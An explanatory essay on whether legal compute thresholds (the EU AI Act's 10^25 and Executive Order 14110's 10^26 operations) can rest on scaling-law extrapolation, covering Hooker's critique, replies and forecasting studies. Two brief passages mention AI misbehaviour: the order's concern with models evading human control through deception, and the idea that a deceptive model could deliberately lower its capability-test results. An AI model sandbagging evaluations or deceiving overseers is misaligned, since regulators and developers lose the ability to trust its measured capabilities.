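# Can compute thresholds in AI governance rely on scaling law extrapolation?

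## 2020 to 2023: How scaling laws led to legal limits of 10^25 and 10^26 operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on an AI model's developer or presumes the model to be risky. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The two best-known thresholds date from late 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^26 operations in October, and negotiators of the European Union's AI Act agreed on 10^25 in December. Only a few companies were training models on that scale at the time.

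Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable general-purpose models early. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, but a developer has to plan and pay for compute in advance. Scaling laws connect the two through formulas, fitted to models that researchers have already trained, that relate performance to compute, model size and data. Applying such a formula to training runs larger than those used to fit it is extrapolation. How far legislation can rely on this extrapolation has been disputed since 2024, when the computer scientist Sara Hooker charged that nobody had justified the thresholds.

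### Counting the operations

For language models there is a simple estimate of training compute. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. Then

C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two come from multiplying by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum, and about four more come from working backward through the model to find how the parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American threshold of 10^26.

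Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a thousand of these chips would need roughly a year to reach 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because real training runs do not keep chips working at full speed. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) list both methods, calling the first "architecture-based" and this one "hardware-based".

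### What the scaling laws predict

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the losses lay close to a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute, if used efficiently, cut the loss by about 11 percent.

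Kaplan's group concluded that a developer with a growing budget should spend most of it on larger models and rather little on more text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula for the loss L is

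L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

With 20 tokens per parameter, 6ND becomes 120N², so the compute budget alone fixes the size of the model, the amount of text and the predicted loss:

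| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.77 |

Predicted loss falls by about 0.05 between the EU limit of 10^25 operations and the American limit of 10^26. A model at the EU limit assigns the correct next token a probability of about 15.7 percent (a geometric average), compared with about 16.5 percent at the American limit. The curve has no kink at either limit, and each tenfold increase in compute brings an improvement about 30 percent smaller than the one before. Someone relying only on this curve could defend a limit of 10^24 or 10^27 just as well.

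These figures are extrapolations. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's group built to test their scaling law, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The EU limit is about 17 times that amount, and the US limit is about 170 times.

The predicted loss also depends on how a developer divides compute between parameters and training tokens. DeepMind trained its earlier model Gopher with nearly as many operations as Chinchilla, but used 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a slightly wider gap than the one it predicts between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

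### From compute to risk

Regulators care about harm, but scaling laws only relate training compute to loss. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability (what a model can do on actual tasks), and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, although they defend it as the best first filter available.

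The link between loss and capability is less regular than the curve above. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, gives the example of arithmetic in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early models scored close to zero, and then performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because steady progress looks sudden if only an exactly right answer earns a point. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a regulator much, since an exactly right answer is often what matters. A small fall in loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do, or hardly any change.

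The risk a model poses depends on the world outside it as well as on its capabilities. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI and are able to, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society copes with attacks and failures. Under Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, but a count of training operations doesn't show how many people will use the model.

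### Executive Order 14110: 10^26 operations

The American order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by capability rather than compute. These were broadly capable models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said experts did not know how to tell which models fit that description.

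The order left the technical definition to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to update it regularly. Until the Secretary acted, the reporting duties covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the limit was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, but Heim and Koessler point out that research on scaling laws for these tools is thin, and they are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology at all.

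A company that crossed the line had to tell the government about its training plans and their security, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. It did not need a license. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The Commerce Department later proposed a regulation for these reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but President Trump revoked the order when he entered office in January 2025.

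The section of the order that contains the two limits gives no reason for either. The closest thing to an official explanation is a senior administration official's remark, quoted by CIO Dive, that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and is aimed at "the next generation of models". Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the number "arbitrary". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model and the leading public system, was rumored to have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the 10^26 limit was about five times GPT-4's compute. The official's remark explains why the limit was not lower, but not why it was set at five times GPT-4's compute rather than three or fifty times.

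### The EU AI Act: 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act, by contrast, uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as the number of users. A model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations.

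*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. *Recital 112* justifies this early notice on the grounds that developers allocate compute up front. A provider can contest the classification, but it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk.

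Article 55 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models that stay in the category, beyond those that apply to all general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties, which have applied since August 2025, go further than the American order did because providers must reduce the risks they find as well as report on them.

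Recital 111 of the EU AI Act explains why the Act uses compute. It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", calls for an "initial threshold" supplemented by benchmarks, and says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. That last standard is demanding, because the best-established relationship of training compute is with loss.

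They also defined the count broadly, to include pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). Heim and Koessler object that a cumulative total has no empirical basis, because existing scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training compute alone. In 2024 fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the count, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Yet improvements made after pre-training could improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, so adding their operations to the total barely reflects the gain. Heim and Koessler propose counting only pre-training and setting a lower limit as a safety margin.

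The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, gives the official reason for the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, which is "to capture the most advanced models". A training run of that size costs an estimated tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler estimate about $7 million, but they count only the rental of chips for the final run, at an optimistically low price. The Commission's answer includes no finding that harm becomes likely at 10^25 operations.

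### A limit at the frontier and a limit above it

In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed frontier models, the most capable existing at a given time, between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and models above the frontier between 10^26 and 10^27. The EU limit is at the bottom of the first range and the American limit is at the bottom of the second, so they need different kinds of support.

Regulators can justify a limit at the frontier by examining existing models. When the AI Act became law, 10^25 operations already covered some models in use, including Inflection-2 by official report and GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by outside estimates. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Compute can be used to find those models if, among models of the same period, the ones with more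 compute tend to be more capable. This can be true even if no scaling formula works beyond the data behind it.

The American limit of 10^26 operations was above the training compute of any known model at the time. Using it required a forecast that models with at least five times the compute of GPT-4 would do things that warrant the government's attention. Scaling laws provide part of that forecast, a predicted loss of about 1.80, but other evidence is needed to infer capabilities and risks from that loss.

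One defense of the limits relies less on prediction. Heim and Koessler argue that models above the frontier are the most important ones to include because their dangerous capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to foresee. Uncertainty about those capabilities is then a reason to require reporting, which is a way to find out what the models can do. This seems a sound argument for setting some limit above the frontier, at least where the duty is as light as reporting, but it gives little basis for choosing between 10^26 and 10^27, which appeared in other proposals.

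Both limits soon shift relative to the frontier, because the compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, which raises the frontier tenfold in about 20 months. Heim and Koessler read the EU definition as referring to a changing set of models, since drafters who meant the models of a particular date would have named the date. On that reading, the number has to follow the frontier, and the Commission has the power to amend it. If it stays at 10^25, it falls below the frontier and covers models that are no longer among the most advanced. The same growth brings real models up to 10^26, and evaluators can then test directly what the American order's drafters had to guess.

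## 2024: Hooker's case against compute thresholds and the replies

Sara Hooker published the fullest critique of compute thresholds in July 2024, a few weeks before the EU AI Act entered into force. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research lab of Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Cohere published a short version for policymakers the same month, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

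Hooker was right to complain that no government had justified its choice of number. But she also argued that the science could not have supported any particular number, and defenders of thresholds set out to answer that second claim.

### Small models that beat large ones

Much of Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released language models on standard tests. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in two years. More and more large models also scored below the best small one. Falcon 180B (180 billion parameters) scored below Meta's Llama 3 8B (8 billion). BLOOM (176 billion) scored below Aya 23 8B, a model from Hooker's own lab with 4.5 percent as many parameters.

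These pairs compare models by parameters, though, while the laws count operations. A small model can take a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. A scaling law can predict that such a model will outperform BLOOM, which was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter. Hoffmann's group at DeepMind recommended 20. Their formula gives BLOOM a loss of 1.99, and it predicts that a model with 8 billion parameters would match that loss after about 3.7 trillion tokens, at less than half of BLOOM's compute. By 2024 such amounts of text were ordinary, and Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 8B.

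Falcon is a better example for Hooker. Its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Llama 3 8B took. The formula predicts a loss of 1.88 for Falcon and 1.95 for Llama, so Falcon should have performed better. DeepMind's constants don't transfer exactly to other companies' data, but Llama probably did better because Meta had better data and methods. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker used both pairs again in a 2025 paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. The same qualification applies there.

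Neither pair refutes scaling laws, because a scaling law describes the effect of more compute when the method and the kind of data stay the same, and models from different years differ in both. The Falcon case does show that the same number of operations yields more capable models over time. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, although better data accounts for part of it.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold a year, as summarized in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). At that rate, the compute needed halves roughly every eight months and falls by a factor of about 22.6 over three years. A capability that initially takes 10^25 operations would take about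 4.4 × 10^23 three years later, which is less than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

Newer estimates vary enormously. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the saving at about 1.6 times a year if data and model size stay fixed. Ho returned to the question in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with a best guess of ten times a year and an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and found a median saving of 16 times a year, or 60 times with a different weighting. If each rate held for three years, the same 10^25 operations would shrink as follows:

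| Yearly saving | What the estimate covers | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Methods alone, with data and model size fixed | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | All training, including post-training | 10^22 |
| 16 times | Cheapest models at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 2.4 × 10^21 |

The higher figures rest on few models and on benchmark scores, which developers can inflate by training for the test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also arrives at a median of about ten times a year, but its individual estimates range from 2 to 400, and it describes the method as "quite unreliable". Still, it is hard to doubt that models are getting more from the same compute. Unlike Hooker's pairs, the two models in a comparison by Epoch AI were trained with about the same amount of compute,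 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

One yearly rate of algorithmic progress probably doesn't apply to models of every size either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Most of the other innovations the researchers tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The results should be treated with caution because the experiments were tiny and the researchers extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models. If they are right, no fixed yearly reduction would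 keep a legal compute limit at a constant level of capability, and better methods help developers more the more compute they have.

Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains are a problem for compute thresholds and say they create a regulatory dilemma. Lowering the threshold would keep it covering models of the same capability, but it would also cover startups and academics with few resources. Raising it would exempt these groups, but also capable models. They add that efficiency gains determine only how fast the threshold might have to fall, because society may learn to cope with a capability and not need to regulate every model that has it.

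Transformer's October 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives the defenders a better reply. It concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that "frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute". Better methods let a small developer catch up with last year's best model, but they also let a rich developer build something new. Regulators who want to examine a dangerous capability when it first appears can therefore start with the largest training runs. But Hooker is right that a fixed threshold will not work for long if they want to cover every model that has the capability.

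Developers also have a reason to stay under any threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the spring of 2024, points out that banks regulated by size still want to grow, whereas compute is a cost that companies already try to cut. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer using a given method cannot cut compute without getting a worse model, and that benchmark scores would be much easier to manipulate than compute. Their first point is true of ordinary training but less so of distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Epoch AI cites the early case of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. Someone still has to train the teacher, so a threshold at the frontier would cover that company, though perhaps not a company that distills the model.

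### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Hooker next questions the extrapolation itself. She writes that scaling laws have only held up for loss, not for the abilities that worry regulators. Each data point in a scaling law is a trained model, and training is expensive, so researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 points. Small errors grow as they extend the curve. A company planning its next training run extrapolates only a short way, but policymakers need precision over a much longer range, which Hooker calls "exactly the type of extrapolation we are currently worst at".

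Hooker concedes that code generation has followed a fairly predictable power law across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Since hacking involves writing code, this suggests that forecasts may be more useful for some of the risks that worry governments than for others. However, a model can be good at short programming exercises and still fail to break into anything. She concludes that governments should name the risks they have in mind so that researchers can try to forecast them. The complaint about small samples also applies less to the best-known work, because Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 models. Even so, Hooker notes that researchers have had trouble reproducing some results on loss under slightly different assumptions.

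There is hardly any dispute on the central point. Heim and Koessler, who cite Hooker on the weakness of compute as a proxy for risk, say forecasts of capabilities are probably still "highly unreliable". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* is slightly more hopeful. It describes compute as a reasonable basis for estimating what a model can do before later improvements, but agrees that the relationship is not smooth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which may fail at amounts of compute beyond current experience.

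Hooker is right on this point, but how much it weakens the case for a threshold depends on how much extrapolation the threshold requires. The American threshold of 10^26 operations was only about five times GPT-4's rumored compute. Predicting loss over that range is closer to planning the next training run than to the long extrapolations she criticizes, though a factor of five may be enough to produce unexpected abilities. A threshold that stays in force for five years requires a long extrapolation wherever it starts, because compute growing fourfold a year rises about a thousandfold in that time.

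The American order's separate limit for biology, 10^23 operations, was an early example of a threshold that nobody had tied to a risk. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, and Hooker saw no sign that models of this kind were decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Developers could also easily avoid the limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, which left them subject only to the much higher general limit.

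### A percentile instead of a fixed number

Hooker argues that fixed limits work in medicine and on the roads because quantities such as birth weight follow a bell curve that barely changes from year to year. The compute, size and training data of notable AI models are heavily skewed toward a few enormous values, and they change fast. The bell shape probably matters less than she suggests. Cohere gives a better explanation, that those fields have direct and well-documented evidence connecting the measured quantity to harm. The dangers to a two-kilogram baby are also much the same each year, while the model that 10^25 operations can produce keeps changing.

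Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank models by an index combining compute with other measures, such as tests for biological risk and ratings of general performance, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. They could rank general-purpose and specialized models separately. Her precedent is the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so rises with wages. She expects the scheme to give regulators a steady supply of models to examine each year, including models already in use, and so help new government institutes gain the practical experience they lack.

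A developer planning a training run does not know what its competitors will release that year, so it cannot know whether its model will rank in the top tenth. A regulator could fix that by using the previous year's ranking to set a number for the coming year. The test scores in the index are a harder problem because they don't exist until there is a model to test. Before training, the regulator would have only the compute part of the index, perhaps with the planned model size and data, so it would be using something close to a compute threshold.

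A percentile threshold also selects the same share of models however dangerous they are. If developers released 200 models in a year, the top 5 percent would be 10 models, whether none of the 200 were dangerous or 30 were. If they released 2,000, mostly small variations on existing ones, the regulator would have to examine 100. Hooker's scheme is a sensible way to decide which released models deserve a closer look, but it cannot flag models early, as lawmakers wanted compute thresholds to do.

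Heim and Koessler describe a simpler moving limit, set at the size of the largest training run so far or at a tenth of it. A developer could check this limit before starting a run, provided the size of the largest run is public. They also object, with some justification, that Hooker misdescribes the existing laws. Both the American order and the EU AI Act allow their thresholds to be updated, though it was unclear whether officials would do so. The EU's criteria for designating models below the threshold also include data quality, test results and numbers of users, so they partly resemble Hooker's index.

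### Compute as a first filter

In their August 2024 version, Heim and Koessler write that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what compute thresholds are for. They propose that crossing a threshold should first bring a model to the government's attention and oblige the developer to test it. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and precautions that turn out to be unnecessary should lapse. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although having many users does not prove that a platform is harmful.

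For this purpose, a measure has to be available early and easy to check, and compute does well on both. Cloud providers can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Measures that track risk more closely are harder to use. Capability tests require a trained model, and a developer, or conceivably a deceptive model, could deliberately lower the results. "Effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for algorithmic efficiency, would in principle account for the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. But it also requires measurements of a trained model, researchers disagree on how to calculate it, and publishing it could reveal a company's technical progress to competitors. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

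The filter argument is convincing as a defense of reporting and testing, and so of the American order. It fits the EU AI Act less well, because the Act also imposes a duty to mitigate systemic risks. Heim and Koessler suggest that the Act's codes of practice can reconcile this duty with the filter argument by linking particular safeguards to test results. Until a code does so, Hooker's objection to treating compute as a measure of risk has some force against the Act.

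In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation, or whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Transformer responds that somebody has to decide which systems to evaluate. Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive. Requiring them for every new model would ruin many startups, and most of the models tested would be ones that nobody had reason to fear.

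This is a good answer to Newsom but only a partial answer to Hooker, who would also examine a small share of models closely. However, her index requires at least some test scores for all the others, since a regulator can't rank models it hasn't measured.

Transformer also suggests setting a limit between GPT-4's compute and that expected for its successor, testing every model above it, and raising the limit if nothing dangerous turns up. This needs less forecasting because checks replace a prediction of when danger begins, but it still assumes that danger will appear first in the largest training runs. Transformer admits that this assumption is less safe given OpenAI's o1, which gains ability by reasoning at length before it answers. As a backstop, which it calls "a bit of a fudge", it mentions a clause in some versions of the California bill that extended the duties to models with similar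 capabilities, whatever their compute.

By the end of 2024 the two camps disagreed about less than the titles of their publications suggest. Cohere acknowledges that compute can be quantified and verified from outside, and is often known early. Hooker would keep it as one part of an index and wants governments to specify more carefully how to count it. Even Hyperdimensional would accept reporting requirements for frontier models. On the other side, Heim and Koessler want thresholds to change over time and to be used alongside other measures, and they don't want final decisions about safeguards to be based on compute alone.

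They differ more over present harms. Hooker notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private training data, and that these problems appear far below either threshold, so a law aimed at much larger future models misses them. Heim and Koessler reply that such harms call for different rules. The EU AI Act, for instance, applies copyright duties to general-purpose models of any size and regulates discrimination where companies use AI, such as in hiring. This reply answers Hooker's objection only where a government has such rules in addition to a compute threshold.

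Hooker and her opponents still disagree about how much evidence a threshold needs. Hooker wants scientific support for a specific number before it becomes law, partly because laws are hard to change and other governments copy them. Her opponents think uncertainty about the next models is enough reason to examine them. That uncertainty is enough to justify a duty as light as reporting, but the more a law demands of developers whose models exceed the threshold, the more reasonable it is to ask for the evidence that Hooker found missing.

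## 2022 to 2026: Tests of whether compute predicts what models can do

Researchers have tested the link between compute and capability since before either threshold became law, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a formula predicted test scores to within about two percentage points, but in another, fewer than half of the tasks followed a predictable curve. Much of the conflict disappears when three questions are separated: whether a developer can forecast the capabilities of its own next model, whether compute can be used to rank the capabilities of models from different developers, and whether anyone can forecast when a dangerous ability will appear. The best results are on the first question, which matters least to a compute threshold.

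### GPT-4 and the dispute over emergence

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the most impressive forecast. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

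The omission of the hardest problems matters because forecasters have no trend to extend unless small models succeed at least occasionally. Jason Wei and colleagues had collected many cases with no such trend in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic is a standard example.

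Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method produces many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 percent. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a smooth curve.

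Partial credit does not smooth out every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite later work in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent" under other scoring methods. A smooth curve also helps forecasters only if someone has found the right quantity to measure before the jump.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, even though these tests don't require models to get a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and other colleagues explained why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve tests.

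A tester starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of this probability follows compute closely, much as loss does. The tester then compares the right answer's probability with those of the wrong answers on offer, and awards a point if the right answer has the highest. At each step from the logarithm to the point, the relationship with compute gets weaker. An invented example shows how a better model can get a worse score:

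| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 4% | 8% |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 2%, 1%, 1% | 10%, 1%, 1% |
| Right answer's share among the four | 50% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns a higher probability to the right answer, but it has also learned to favor a tempting wrong one. A scaling law for the right answer doesn't predict the probabilities of the wrong ones, so a forecaster would have to predict those as well. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but it can't remove an error that many questions share.

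### Forecasting a developer's next model

Lourie and colleagues examined how often task scores follow a simple curve by plotting scores against loss for 46 tasks from an experiment by Samir Gadre and colleagues (2024). Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, as the models got better at predicting text, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped, were too noisy to show a pattern, or showed no trend. Gadre's group had found that the error averaged over tasks followed loss closely, so an average can be predictable even when most of the individual tasks are not.

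The 39 percent is not a general success rate, because Lourie's group sorted curves by shape and did not measure how far off a forecast would be at larger amounts of compute. The shapes also changed with the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre's models but followed a clean curve for another team, whose experiment used a different architecture and number of answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the other team's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 28 failures and some of the 18 successes might therefore disappear in a better experiment.

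Researchers at Apple got much better results by skipping loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

The values of A and α differ from test to test. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. Each time compute grows enough to halve the right-hand side, accuracy becomes the square root of its previous value. Starting from 0.4 percent, accuracy would rise to 6, 25, 50, 71 and then 84 percent. The first step is barely visible, although it follows the same rule as the others.

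Krajewski's group fitted the formula to runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations and then predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Over twelve tests, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on school mathematics problems. The group also tried the usual two-step method, which predicts the probability a model gives to right answers and then converts that into accuracy. In that comparison, the two-step predictions were off by more than 4 points and the direct predictions by 1.5, because errors from the first step grew in the second. Calculating scores through the chain from compute to loss to capability therefore seems to work poorly, even if the chain may be a good explanation of why compute matters.

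These results come with conditions. The researchers fitted the curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too erratic, and the predictions became reliable only above an amount of compute that varied by task. The method therefore leaves out the part of the curve that matters to someone worried about a new ability. The mix of training data also had to stay the same. When the researchers trained models on ordinary web text alone, without added code and mathematics, the models still improved at general questions but stayed at chance on code and mathematics tests. So two models trained with the same number of operations can have quite different abilities.

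The largest test run used about 4 × 10^22 operations, 1/250 of the EU threshold, and the team tested only one standard design and did not test post-training. OpenAI's coding forecast spanned a thousandfold range of compute, as Krajewski and colleagues note, but covered only one kind of task.

Even loss is harder to extrapolate than OpenAI's success suggests. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. That model is about eight times the size of the largest one in the fit and needs roughly 60 times the compute if the amount of text grows in proportion. The prediction was accurate when the researchers tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but with only four, no scaling law was visible. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, which probably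 explains some of the trouble Hooker had pointed to with reproducing scaling laws.

Long extrapolations remained unreliable even with careful tuning. Lourie's group repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 training runs each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the samples gave very different estimates of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

A developer that keeps its data and methods fixed can therefore forecast a moderately larger model's loss and its average scores on familiar tests. These forecasts help with planning, but neither the EU nor the American threshold requires them, because a developer only needs to forecast how much compute a model will use to know whether it will cross either threshold.

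### Comparing models from different developers

A threshold at the frontier, such as the EU's 10^25 operations, has to sort models from companies that use different data and methods. The evidence that compute predicts what models can do is weaker across such models, though a threshold also needs less precise predictions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, whatever their size, architecture or training settings. A 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on this finding. They checked it on two variants of the transformer and found that the accuracy of both on several simple tests followed the same line when plotted against loss. The rule can hold even where nobody knows in advance which capabilities a given loss will bring. It applies only to models trained on the same data, so it cannot be used to compare models from competing companies,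 which do not share theirs.

The text used to measure loss can also change which training data looks better. In a 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. On a test of reading conversations, one collection looked better when they measured loss on web text, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code. A regulator that replaced compute with loss would have to choose which text to measure it on, and that choice could decide which company's model ranked higher.

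Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether standard curves for converting loss into accuracy carry over from one family of models to another. They fitted the curves to models with up to a billion parameters, then applied them to two unfamiliar families, which had different training data and designs and included models with up to 12 billion parameters. The errors were about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models, even though the researchers supplied the true loss and only had to predict its conversion to accuracy.

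Hu's group also trained a small neural network to make the predictions. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for the standard curves. It ranked competing models correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the network needs data from the first fifth of a training run, so it can't help a regulator that wants to act before training starts.

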